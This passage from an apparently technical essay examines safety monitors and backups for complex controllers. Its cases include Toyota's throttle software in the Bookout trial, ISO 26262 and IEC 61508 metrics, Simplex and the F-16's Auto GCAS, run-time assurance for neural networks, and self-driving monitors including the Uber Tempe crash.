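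The complaints gave little evidence of an electronic cause. They rose after publicity and did not rise consistently when Toyota's models changed to electronic throttles. The Department of Transportation identified sticking and trapped accelerator pedals as mechanical causes, and NASA added that some drivers press the wrong pedal, though nobody could estimate how many. But only about one vehicle in 100,000 drew a complaint each year, so a rare software failure could easily go unnoticed among the complaints. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the investigation, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to tell how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

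### What the jury heard in Bookout v. Toyota

A 2005 Camry crashed in 2007, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Cole Legal Group's *Toyota Plaintiffs Target Vehicle Electronics* (2013) describes the resulting Oklahoma trial as the first in which plaintiffs blamed the vehicle's electronics for such a crash.

Their software expert was Michael Barr, whose team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argued that the software could malfunction and that the monitoring had gaps. The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, one of which calculated the throttle command. The court allowed him to name it only as Task X. If Task X stopped, another task would keep running the throttle motor on the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. Barr argued that one wrong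 bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task.

Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, including the fuel cut. Barr argued that the conditions for NASA's hypothetical failure had a common cause, which would make the failure more likely than if each condition had to arise independently. When Task X stopped, the fuel cut stopped with it, and neither the watchdog timer nor the monitor chip was designed to detect that the task had stopped.

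Barr and NASA also disagreed about facts:

| Feature of the 2005 Camry | NASA's account | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| What reset the watchdog timer | The task with the lowest priority | A timer interrupt |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Duplicate copies to protect throttle variables | Present | Missing for the throttle command itself |
| Use of the stack, the memory for temporary data | 41%, a figure that Barr says Toyota gave NASA | 94% |

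Tests in which engineers stopped each task in turn give some support to Barr's account of the watchdog timer. In at least one test, nothing detected that the idle task had stopped. If this was the lowest-priority task, as its name suggests, the watchdog timer as NASA described it should have caught the failure. But even that timer could have missed the loss of Task X, because the lowest-priority task runs whenever the others leave it time.

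In these tests, the monitors missed the loss of 15 of the 24 tasks at least once, and the watchdog timer caught the loss of only one. Many of the tasks did jobs such as firing the spark in one cylinder, and losing one of those would not open the throttle, so these figures don't measure the monitors' coverage. But in one test of the loss of Task X, the car accelerated from a set speed of 68 miles per hour to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

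The monitor chip could detect the loss of Task X by checking the brake signal, but only after the driver moved the brake pedal. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, even lightly, the check did not act until the driver took their foot fully off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. Pumping the brakes isn't a good remedy either, because NASA found that doing so with the throttle wide open can use up the vacuum that assists the brakes.

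Barr proposed a simple extra check that would restart the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip had enough memory and already received the necessary signals, so he estimated that the check would add nothing to the cost of each car. A restart at speed would cause only a brief, barely noticeable drop in engine speed, so a false alarm would do little harm. Barr linked the idea to E-Gas Level 3, although checking whether the throttle's behaviour makes sense is closer to the job of Level 2.

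Barr's team appears to have been the first outside the supplier to examine the software on the monitor chip, which was supposed to justify trust in the main processor. Satoshi Ishii, a Toyota manager, testified that the company did not receive the source code and would not have reviewed its design. According to Barr's slides, NASA did not receive the code either.

Philip Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, set out the usual rules for such a design in a blog post, *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014). The monitor should run on separate hardware and be able to restore safety without help from the monitored component. The post quotes British guidelines for vehicle software from 1994, which had already recommended considering an independent monitor processor for the more critical functions. By Koopman's rules, putting the fail-safes in Task X was a serious mistake. E-Gas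 also doesn't meet the rule about separate hardware, because its Level 2 shares a processor with Level 1 and relies on Level 3 to make up for it.

The Camry's main processor in turn depended on the monitor chip. NASA reported that the pedal signals passed through the monitor chip, which converted them to digital form, before reaching the main processor. A companion post to *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* warns that a converter shared by duplicate sensors can corrupt both readings at once in a way that nothing else in the system can detect.

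### The dispute over the cause

The tests showed what could happen after Task X stopped, but not that it had stopped in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and blamed a design that left no record of such failures after a restart. He thought the loss of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash, based partly on circumstantial evidence, such as testimony that the driver had braked and the absence of any sign of a trapped pedal or mechanical fault. He was less guarded in a post that appears in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), claiming that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for.

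Toyota's expert answered that the throttle system had several layers of protection and that the brake check was designed as a fail-safe. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that Toyota asked the court in a separate federal case to strike Barr's report. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputed the technical basis of the Task X testimony. Its author disclosed that, after he reviewed the trial materials, several carmakers had hired his company.

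The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. A civil verdict needs only a balance of probabilities, so this one did not prove what caused the crash. The theory about the crash requires a particular memory error that left no trace. The gaps in the monitoring are much better established, because engineers could reproduce them in a test car.

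### Latent faults in ISO 26262

NASA's other hypothetical cause of unintended acceleration involved a latent fault. Investigators found a tin whisker, a fine metal crystal, in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. It had grown between two contacts and connected the signals of the two pedal sensors. This fault did not open the throttle by itself. But if it arose while the car was off and the driver then started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer recorded no fault. A second, specific electrical fault could then imitate a pressed pedal. NHTSA examined data from 188 Toyotas whose owners had complained and found no proof that this had happened.

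ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls a fault latent if it is dangerous only in combination with another fault, and neither a monitor nor the driver notices it within a set time. A clear warning to the driver can therefore prevent a fault from being latent. The 2005 Camry predates the standard, which first appeared in 2011. NASA remarked that the car had a distinctive red light for brake failures, but only the general "check engine" light for throttle failures.

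The standard sets targets for two ratios:

- single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that are dangerous alone) / (total fault rate)
- latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (total fault rate − rate of faults that are dangerous alone)

A fault is dangerous alone if no monitor catches it and it can cause harm without a second fault. For the most critical functions, the targets are at least 99% for the single-point fault metric and 90% for the latent fault metric. Suppose the hardware of a throttle system develops 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 10 are dangerous alone and 80 are latent. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%, and the latent fault metric is 1 − 80/990, or about 92%, so the system meets both targets.

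The latent fault metric favours small monitors, perhaps too much. Even if the 80 latent faults were every possible fault of a monitor chip that nobody ever tests, the system would still pass because the rest of its hardware is so much larger. To know whether the monitor will work when needed, an engineer has to look at the monitor's faults separately.

ISO 26262 limits the chain of monitors checking monitors by convention. Engineers can normally ignore combinations of three or more independent faults. They may also develop the tests that look for latent faults to a lower standard than the monitor. This is reasonable only if the faults are independent, so ISO 26262 requires a separate analysis of common causes.

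### Splitting a requirement between a component and its monitor

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A, the least demanding, to D. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. A component with no safety requirement needs only ordinary quality management, or QM. Engineers may split one requirement between two components, which the standard calls decomposition. They can split a D requirement in three ways:

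| Requirement on one component | Requirement on the other |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4. Each component must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, and engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent.

The split between D and QM suits a complex component with a simple monitor, because the monitor has to meet the whole requirement and engineers can change the complex component without repeating the most expensive safety work. E-Gas follows this pattern. Level 2 has to meet the demanding requirement, while engineers develop Level 1 in the ordinary way. Because the two levels share a processor, engineers also have to prevent Level 1 from overwriting Level 2's memory.

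Splitting D into two Bs is harder to justify for software. If each grade stood for a tenfold reduction in failures, adding the grades would mean multiplying the failure rates, which Knight and Leveson's experiment showed to be unsafe. The standard requires evidence of independence, which is supposed to prevent this, but two teams working from the same specification would struggle to supply it. With D and QM, the safety argument does not depend on any figure for the complex component's reliability, but the complex component must still be unable to cause the monitor to fail.

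### How often to test a monitor

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, gives a way to calculate how much regular testing helps. Suppose a protection device, such as a shut-off valve, develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every T hours. Just after a test it works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is:

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

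The approximation holds when λt is small. The chance of failure rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the maximum:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one fault in 114 years, the results are:

| Time between tests | T (hours) | Average probability of failure on demand |
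|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,760 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One month | 730 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One hour-long drive | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Testing the same valve monthly instead of yearly makes it twelve times more dependable. Testing at every start, as in E-Gas, improves dependability far more and requires nothing from the driver.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Faults arise at a constant rate, so the device does not wear out.
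- Every test finds every fault and causes none.
- Engineers repair the device at once, or stop the process it protects until they have.
- Emergencies are no more likely when the device is broken.

The assumption that tests find every fault matters most. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The faults it finds contribute 0.9 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the hidden ones contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³. The device is then slightly worse than one with a perfect yearly test. A test that signals a valve to close without confirming that it does could easily have this effect.

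Adding a second device brings back correlated failures, even if the faults are independent. When engineers test both devices on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The average chance that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, whereas multiplying their average failure probabilities gives only (λT)²/4, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the devices six months apart lowers the chance that both have failed to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. But if just 5% of faults have a cause that disables both devices, these faults add 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, far more than staggering the tests removes.

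The formula λT/2 covers only random hardware faults, such as a corroded contact or a broken spring. These arise during use, so a test can find them and a repair can restore the device. A design fault is present in every copy of the device from the first day. A routine test that does not trigger the fault will pass every time, however often it is run. For design faults, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and verification methods, which may include mathematical proof, instead of applying the formula. If Barr was right about the Camry, its monitor chip could have passed a hardware test every morning and still failed to stop a runaway car whose driver kept a foot on the brake.

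## Switching to a trusted backup: Simplex and the F-16's ground-collision system

An aircraft in flight has no safe state comparable to a car's idling engine, so something has to keep flying it after the monitor rejects the main controller. Engineers therefore add a trusted backup, a simple and well-verified controller that takes over from the complex one. This backup acts only when the monitor triggers it, unlike the one at Sizewell B, so the monitor has to detect the danger while the backup can still recover the aircraft.

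### How Simplex works

Sha (2001) described such a design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- The complex controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it.
- The trusted backup performs less well, but engineers can verify it.
- The monitor, often called the decision logic, determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

According to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), the design is meant to keep the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex controller's features.

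*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. It can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A verified routine then checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts it instead. The final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves, because checking a list's order is much easier than sorting it.

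Such a test is seldom possible for commands to an aircraft or a car, because nobody can say exactly which command is correct. The Simplex monitor therefore tests whether the backup could still regain control after the machine carried out the command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even a poor one; otherwise, the backup takes over. This test depends on the machine and the backup but not on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace it without changing the monitor.

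Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one, written for the 777, optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions where the secondary one can stabilise it.

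Sha calls the 747's control laws simple because they had been in use for more than 25 years and engineers understood them well. He measures complexity by how much checking remains, so a large program counts as simple if engineers have already verified it and don't need to change it. But long service on the 747 is weaker evidence about a different aircraft, and engineers would still have to check the adapted version.

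### A model of complexity and effort

Sha also argued that a simple backup is a better use of a limited budget than several complex versions of the same program. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of teaching slides based on his, starts from three postulates. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few faults are much harder to remove than the first, and every budget is finite. The slides then propose a formula that fits the first two:

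R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

In the slides' example, a program with one unit of complexity and one unit of effort fails once every ten years on average, so k is 0.1 per year. The table compares three ways of spending that one unit of effort. In the third, the backup is a tenth as complex as the main program, and each gets half the effort.

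| Design | Chance of failure in the first year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs with majority voting | 16.7% |
| One complex program and a simple backup | 0.4% |

Three programs do worse than one because each gets only a third of the effort. The 0.4% comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of the main program and the backup, which assumes that they fail independently and that the monitor always switches correctly. The first assumption doesn't matter much, because even if the main program failed every time the backup did, the pair would fail only 2% of the time, as often as the backup alone.

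The formula is assumed rather than measured, and other formulas fit the same postulates. Suppose the failure rate falls with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort halves it. Three programs then have a 6.8% chance of failure, which is better than one program, and the simple backup reduces the chance to 0.2%. The model is therefore a poor argument against N-version programming. It is a stronger argument for a simple backup, provided a program a tenth as complex can do the job and the monitor switches in time.

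### When to switch

Suppose a complex controller is driving a vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the trusted backup can only brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

= 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The monitor must switch to the backup by the time the obstacle is 50 metres away, or the backup can't prevent a collision. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres.

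Engineers could prove that the monitor's program always switches at 50 metres, but the proof would not show that 50 metres is enough. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2.5 m/s every second. It would then need 10 + 80 = 90 metres. The monitor would still switch at 50 metres, exactly as specified, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 14 m/s. Errors in the other assumptions have similar effects:

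| Conditions | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle if the monitor switches at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50 m | 0 |
| The brakes take 1 second to act | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| The true speed is 22 m/s | 59 m | 9.7 m/s |
| The road is wet | 90 m | 14.1 m/s |

If the designers set the switching distance at 90 metres for all roads, the monitor would brake two seconds earlier than necessary on a dry road and would constantly interrupt the complex controller in ordinary traffic. They could instead add a wet-road sensor, but the monitor would then depend on one more part that can fail. Reducing misses therefore means either more false alarms or a more complex monitor. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system accepted a more complex monitor.

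### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. According to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military news release, such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent them.

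The complex controller in this case is the pilot. Sha has a similar example, a pump that gives patients morphine when they press a button and must be safe however often they press it. Auto GCAS works roughly as follows:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path.
2. It compares the path with a digital map of the terrain, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains.
3. It warns the pilot of the danger.
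4. If a collision is imminent, it locks the pilot's controls and flies a recovery manoeuvre.
5. It returns control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) describes the last three steps. The calculation is like the braking example in three dimensions, with a pull-up instead of brakes and a margin of altitude instead of distance.

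The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last. A presentation from the US Air Force and NASA gives the order:

1. Do no harm. The system should take over only if it is reasonably certain that this won't make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The ground-collision system does nothing if it can't establish that the aircraft is in danger or that a recovery would help, according to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*. Car throttle monitors instead treat a missing signal as a failure and cut the power. The rules differ because false alarms have different consequences. A car that loses engine power for no reason can coast to a stop, but an unexpected pull-up can distract or disorient a pilot flying close to the ground. Pilots who experience many unnecessary pull-ups are also likely to switch the system off.

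Once a recovery has begun, however, the pilot's inputs can be dangerous. The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time. Mark Skoog, who took part in the tests, recalls in an account published by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR that even a slight override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft below its minimum altitude. This and discussions with other test pilots changed the team's view. The system therefore avoids impeding the pilot mainly by starting a recovery at the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

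The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. One of the people saved was a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

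The FAA project reports that no F-16 with the system has had an accident of this type. This record is excellent but too short to establish the system's coverage. If 12 real emergencies produced 12 saves and no misses, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that coverage is above about 78%. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Supporting that figure with the same confidence from service alone would take 149 saves without a miss.

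### Whether Auto GCAS is simple

Auto GCAS is complex by most of the usual measures. It needs a terrain map, the aircraft's position on that map, a prediction of how the aircraft will move and a computer that can fly it. An error in any of these can make the system miss an impending collision or raise a false alarm. Only the backup's task is simple, because it just has to get the aircraft away from the ground and then hand back control.

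A much simpler monitor would pull the aircraft up whenever it dropped below a fixed height. It would need no map, but it would interrupt every low-level mission and landing, and it might still act too late in a steep dive or in front of a mountain. The F-16's system uses the map and trajectory prediction to distinguish dangerous flight from deliberate low flying.

Trust in the system therefore depends heavily on flight tests. Over 22 years of development, more than 40 pilots flew a modified F-16 through over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and in 1995 the system prevented the loss of the test aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries in a 2010 project. Engineers then adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude margins to increase protection and reduce false alarms. These tests are better evidence that the recoveries work than the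 12 saves are, but planned tests are not a random sample of the situations in which pilots lose control.

An F-16 disappeared off Taiwan's east coast on 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the accident on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed.

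If he is right, one fault could have deprived both the pilot and the monitor of the information they needed. An earlier upgrade had replaced three separate units on Taiwan's older F-16s with this one computer. Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Taiwan was still testing its version of Auto GCAS, with flight-control software that the United States had released in July.

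### A standard for aircraft with learned components

The standards organisation ASTM International applied the same design to unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, which covers aircraft with "complex functions", including neural networks. According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the aim is to let the manufacturer keep improving the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again, provided the US regulator accepts the monitors and the architecture. This matters for neural networks because each round of training changes their behaviour.

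Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the approach on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line, and this estimate guided the steering. Three monitors made the same estimate using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. A selector chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate at the time, and another component could command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

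To provoke failures, the team trained the network only on morning images and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This showed that the design can work, but a few provoked failures can't establish its coverage. Taxiing is also a favourable case, because the aircraft can stop. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the neural network.

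Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine what current aviation practice would require. The monitor, the switch and the backup all need more assurance than the complex function. If the three have to meet Level A, the most demanding level, the learned component has to satisfy three conditions:

- Its developers assure it to at least Level C.
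- The monitor correctly detects all of its failures in all operating conditions.
- None of its failures can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that separating the components could satisfy the last condition, but doubt that the other two are feasible for neural networks. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves neural networks. If there are several monitors and backups, the logic for choosing between them under uncertainty may be as hard to assure as the component it was meant to make safe.

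### Generating monitors from requirements

Even a simple monitor can contain programming mistakes, such as the one that disabled a monitor on the A340. Engineers can avoid many of these by writing the requirement in a formal language and having a tool generate the program. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes Copilot, a tool used for this at NASA. The monitors it generates use a fixed amount of time and memory. Copilot also writes a separate description of what each small piece of the generated program should calculate, so that other software can prove the piece calculates it correctly.

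In one case, two aircraft were required to stay five nautical miles apart. NASA researchers had already worked out a formula for determining whether a planned manoeuvre will achieve this. The Copilot team encoded the formula and proved properties it should have if it is right, such as giving the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. Such proofs can expose mistakes in the requirement as well as in the program. Random tests also found several faults in an early version of the generator, and another tool found a division by zero caused by a variable that started at zero.

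*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) applies the method to a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The network had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The generated monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network. In 100 ordinary runs, it raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of the failures.

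In the two misses, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, but the pedestrian would be in the same danger either way. They propose adding a rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but on a road the monitor would have to recognise them itself. The 94% detection rate also partly reflects how the test was designed, because the researchers judged the network by the same requirement that the monitor checked.

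When the program is generated automatically, most of the remaining risk therefore lies in the requirement. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, suggests starting from rules that people already use, such as aviation handbooks and highway codes, and updating the formal version after every incident. He says this idea still needs testing. Some rules will be hard to express formally. Goodloe's example is that a car should not "behave erratically", which an adult understands but nobody can easily define. A rule to keep five metres from any object in the car's path is precise, but it may not be what the expert meant.

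### When the backup is not enough

All these designs assume that a backup exists and can cope with whatever state the system is in when it takes over. Goodloe warns that in many fields a safe recovery may be as hard to build as the complex controller. Ordinary autopilots avoid the problem by handing over to the pilots, often without warning, when conditions become difficult. Rushby cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as a case with no truly safe way to fly. A backup could hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady, as pilots in that situation are told to do, but nobody could prove that this would always be safe.

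A weak backup also limits the complex controller. If the vehicle in the braking example had better brakes that only the complex controller could use, the monitor would still have to switch at 50 metres, because the trusted backup couldn't stop any faster. The more the complex controller can do that the backup can't, the more often the monitor will interrupt it unnecessarily.

The monitor, the switch and the backup must all work, so their chances of being imperfect add up. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one is imperfect could be as high as three in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby's formula should use that total rather than the figure for the monitor alone. Several monitors can also start conflicting recoveries, such as when one commands an aircraft to climb and another commands it to descend. Goodloe adds that an attacker who can feed false data to a monitor may be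 able to trigger a recovery and stop the system from doing its job.

Sensors are harder to duplicate than software. In the braking example, the monitor needs only the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle. A radar could supply the distance on an empty test track, but on a busy street, something first has to work out which of the radar's many echoes are obstacles.

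## Self-driving cars: when the monitor must perceive the world

To check a driving decision, a monitor needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a local model and a domain model. The local model records what is around the vehicle, such as lanes, signals, other cars and pedestrians. The domain model describes how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can stop. The formula for stopping distance in the Simplex example is a small domain model, and engineers can write and verify such formulas. The local model of an ordinary street is much harder to verify, because software has to build it from camera images, radar echoes and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and nobody knows how to do that well without machine learning.

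### Where the monitor gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide monitored AI systems by whether the monitor itself needs machine learning. The monitor that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace doesn't need machine learning, because its local model is just the drone's position. Many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage". Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple monitor is enough. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians.

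A monitor for a car on a public street must perceive the car's surroundings. Several proposed monitors for self-driving cars check only the car's planned actions, using rules for avoiding dangerous situations or, in one case, Chinese traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these monitors rely on the same model of the car's surroundings as the driving software. If that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path straight through them, even if it has been proven to apply its rules correctly.

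The monitor could instead have its own, cruder perception system, like the automatic emergency braking on many ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will make such braking standard on cars and light trucks by September 2029. But tests by the American Automobile Association found current systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against side collisions at intersections. Crashes also vary widely, and one official study sorted those by human drivers into 37 categories. Some hazards involve no collision. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency services.

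A crude monitor also affects how the car drives when nothing is wrong, because the driving software may have to give up a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the emergency brakes. But a car has only a few possible emergency responses, essentially braking and swerving, so a last-second monitor may not need information about how the danger arose. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a monitor could work if engineers can show that it always chooses the right response.

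Another option is to give the monitor its own learned perception. This could be simpler than the driving software's, because the monitor doesn't have to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian or work out where either is looking. It could treat everything as an unlabelled object with a safety margin around it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that this simpler perception would be more trustworthy, but say this is hard to demonstrate. The two systems will also sometimes disagree about what is on the street, which causes false alarms.

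Separate perception would not make the failures independent either, because some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, for example, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene.

They suggest using several crude monitors, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce the speed. Another component would recognise the conditions and select the monitor. That component would need assurance too, though its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

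### The emergency braking in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car also had two braking functions that could have acted without her, but Uber had delayed and limited one, and the other was switched off.

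The first belonged to Uber's driving software, which detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Until then, even a perfect rule about braking for obstacles would not have triggered hard braking.

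When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. During that second, it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, but the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

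After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision while decelerating at no more than 7 m/s² and increasing that deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Braking within these limits could no longer prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

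The limit on how fast the braking could build up may have mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. With the gradual build-up, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the one-second delay.

The other braking function was a monitor that Volvo had built into the car, with its own radar and camera. It could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies gave two reasons:

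- The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other.
- The brake module had no way to decide which command should take priority if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gave as the system's maximum speed for avoiding or mitigating a collision with a pedestrian.

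The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving. It also let its software keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

### How a better driver can weaken its monitor

Measuring a car monitor's coverage once and then continuing to improve the driving software assumes that the coverage stays constant. If it did, the accident rate would be the software's rate of dangerous failures multiplied by (1 − coverage), so fewer failures would always mean fewer accidents. Simplex and the ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft both encourage this approach because they let engineers change the complex component without redesigning the monitor.

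*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory, because the monitor's coverage depends on which failures the monitored component produces. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of collisions with things straight ahead but only 20% of those with things coming from the side. The table shows what could happen as the driving software learns.

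| Driving software | Failures ahead, per 10,000 km | Failures to the side, per 10,000 km | Coverage | Crashes with the monitor, per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 8 | 2 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Fewer failures ahead | 2 | 2 | 55% | 1.8 |
| Fewer failures ahead, more to the side | 2 | 3 | 48% | 2.6 |

In the second row, training has removed mostly failures the monitor would have caught, so coverage falls, but the car is still safer. In the third row, the software fails half as often as before training, yet the car crashes more often because the remaining failures are mostly ones the monitor can't avert.

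Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They trained one neural network to drive and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was the same for all five versions and used no machine learning. It read a lidar that the driver did not use, tracked objects, and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed.

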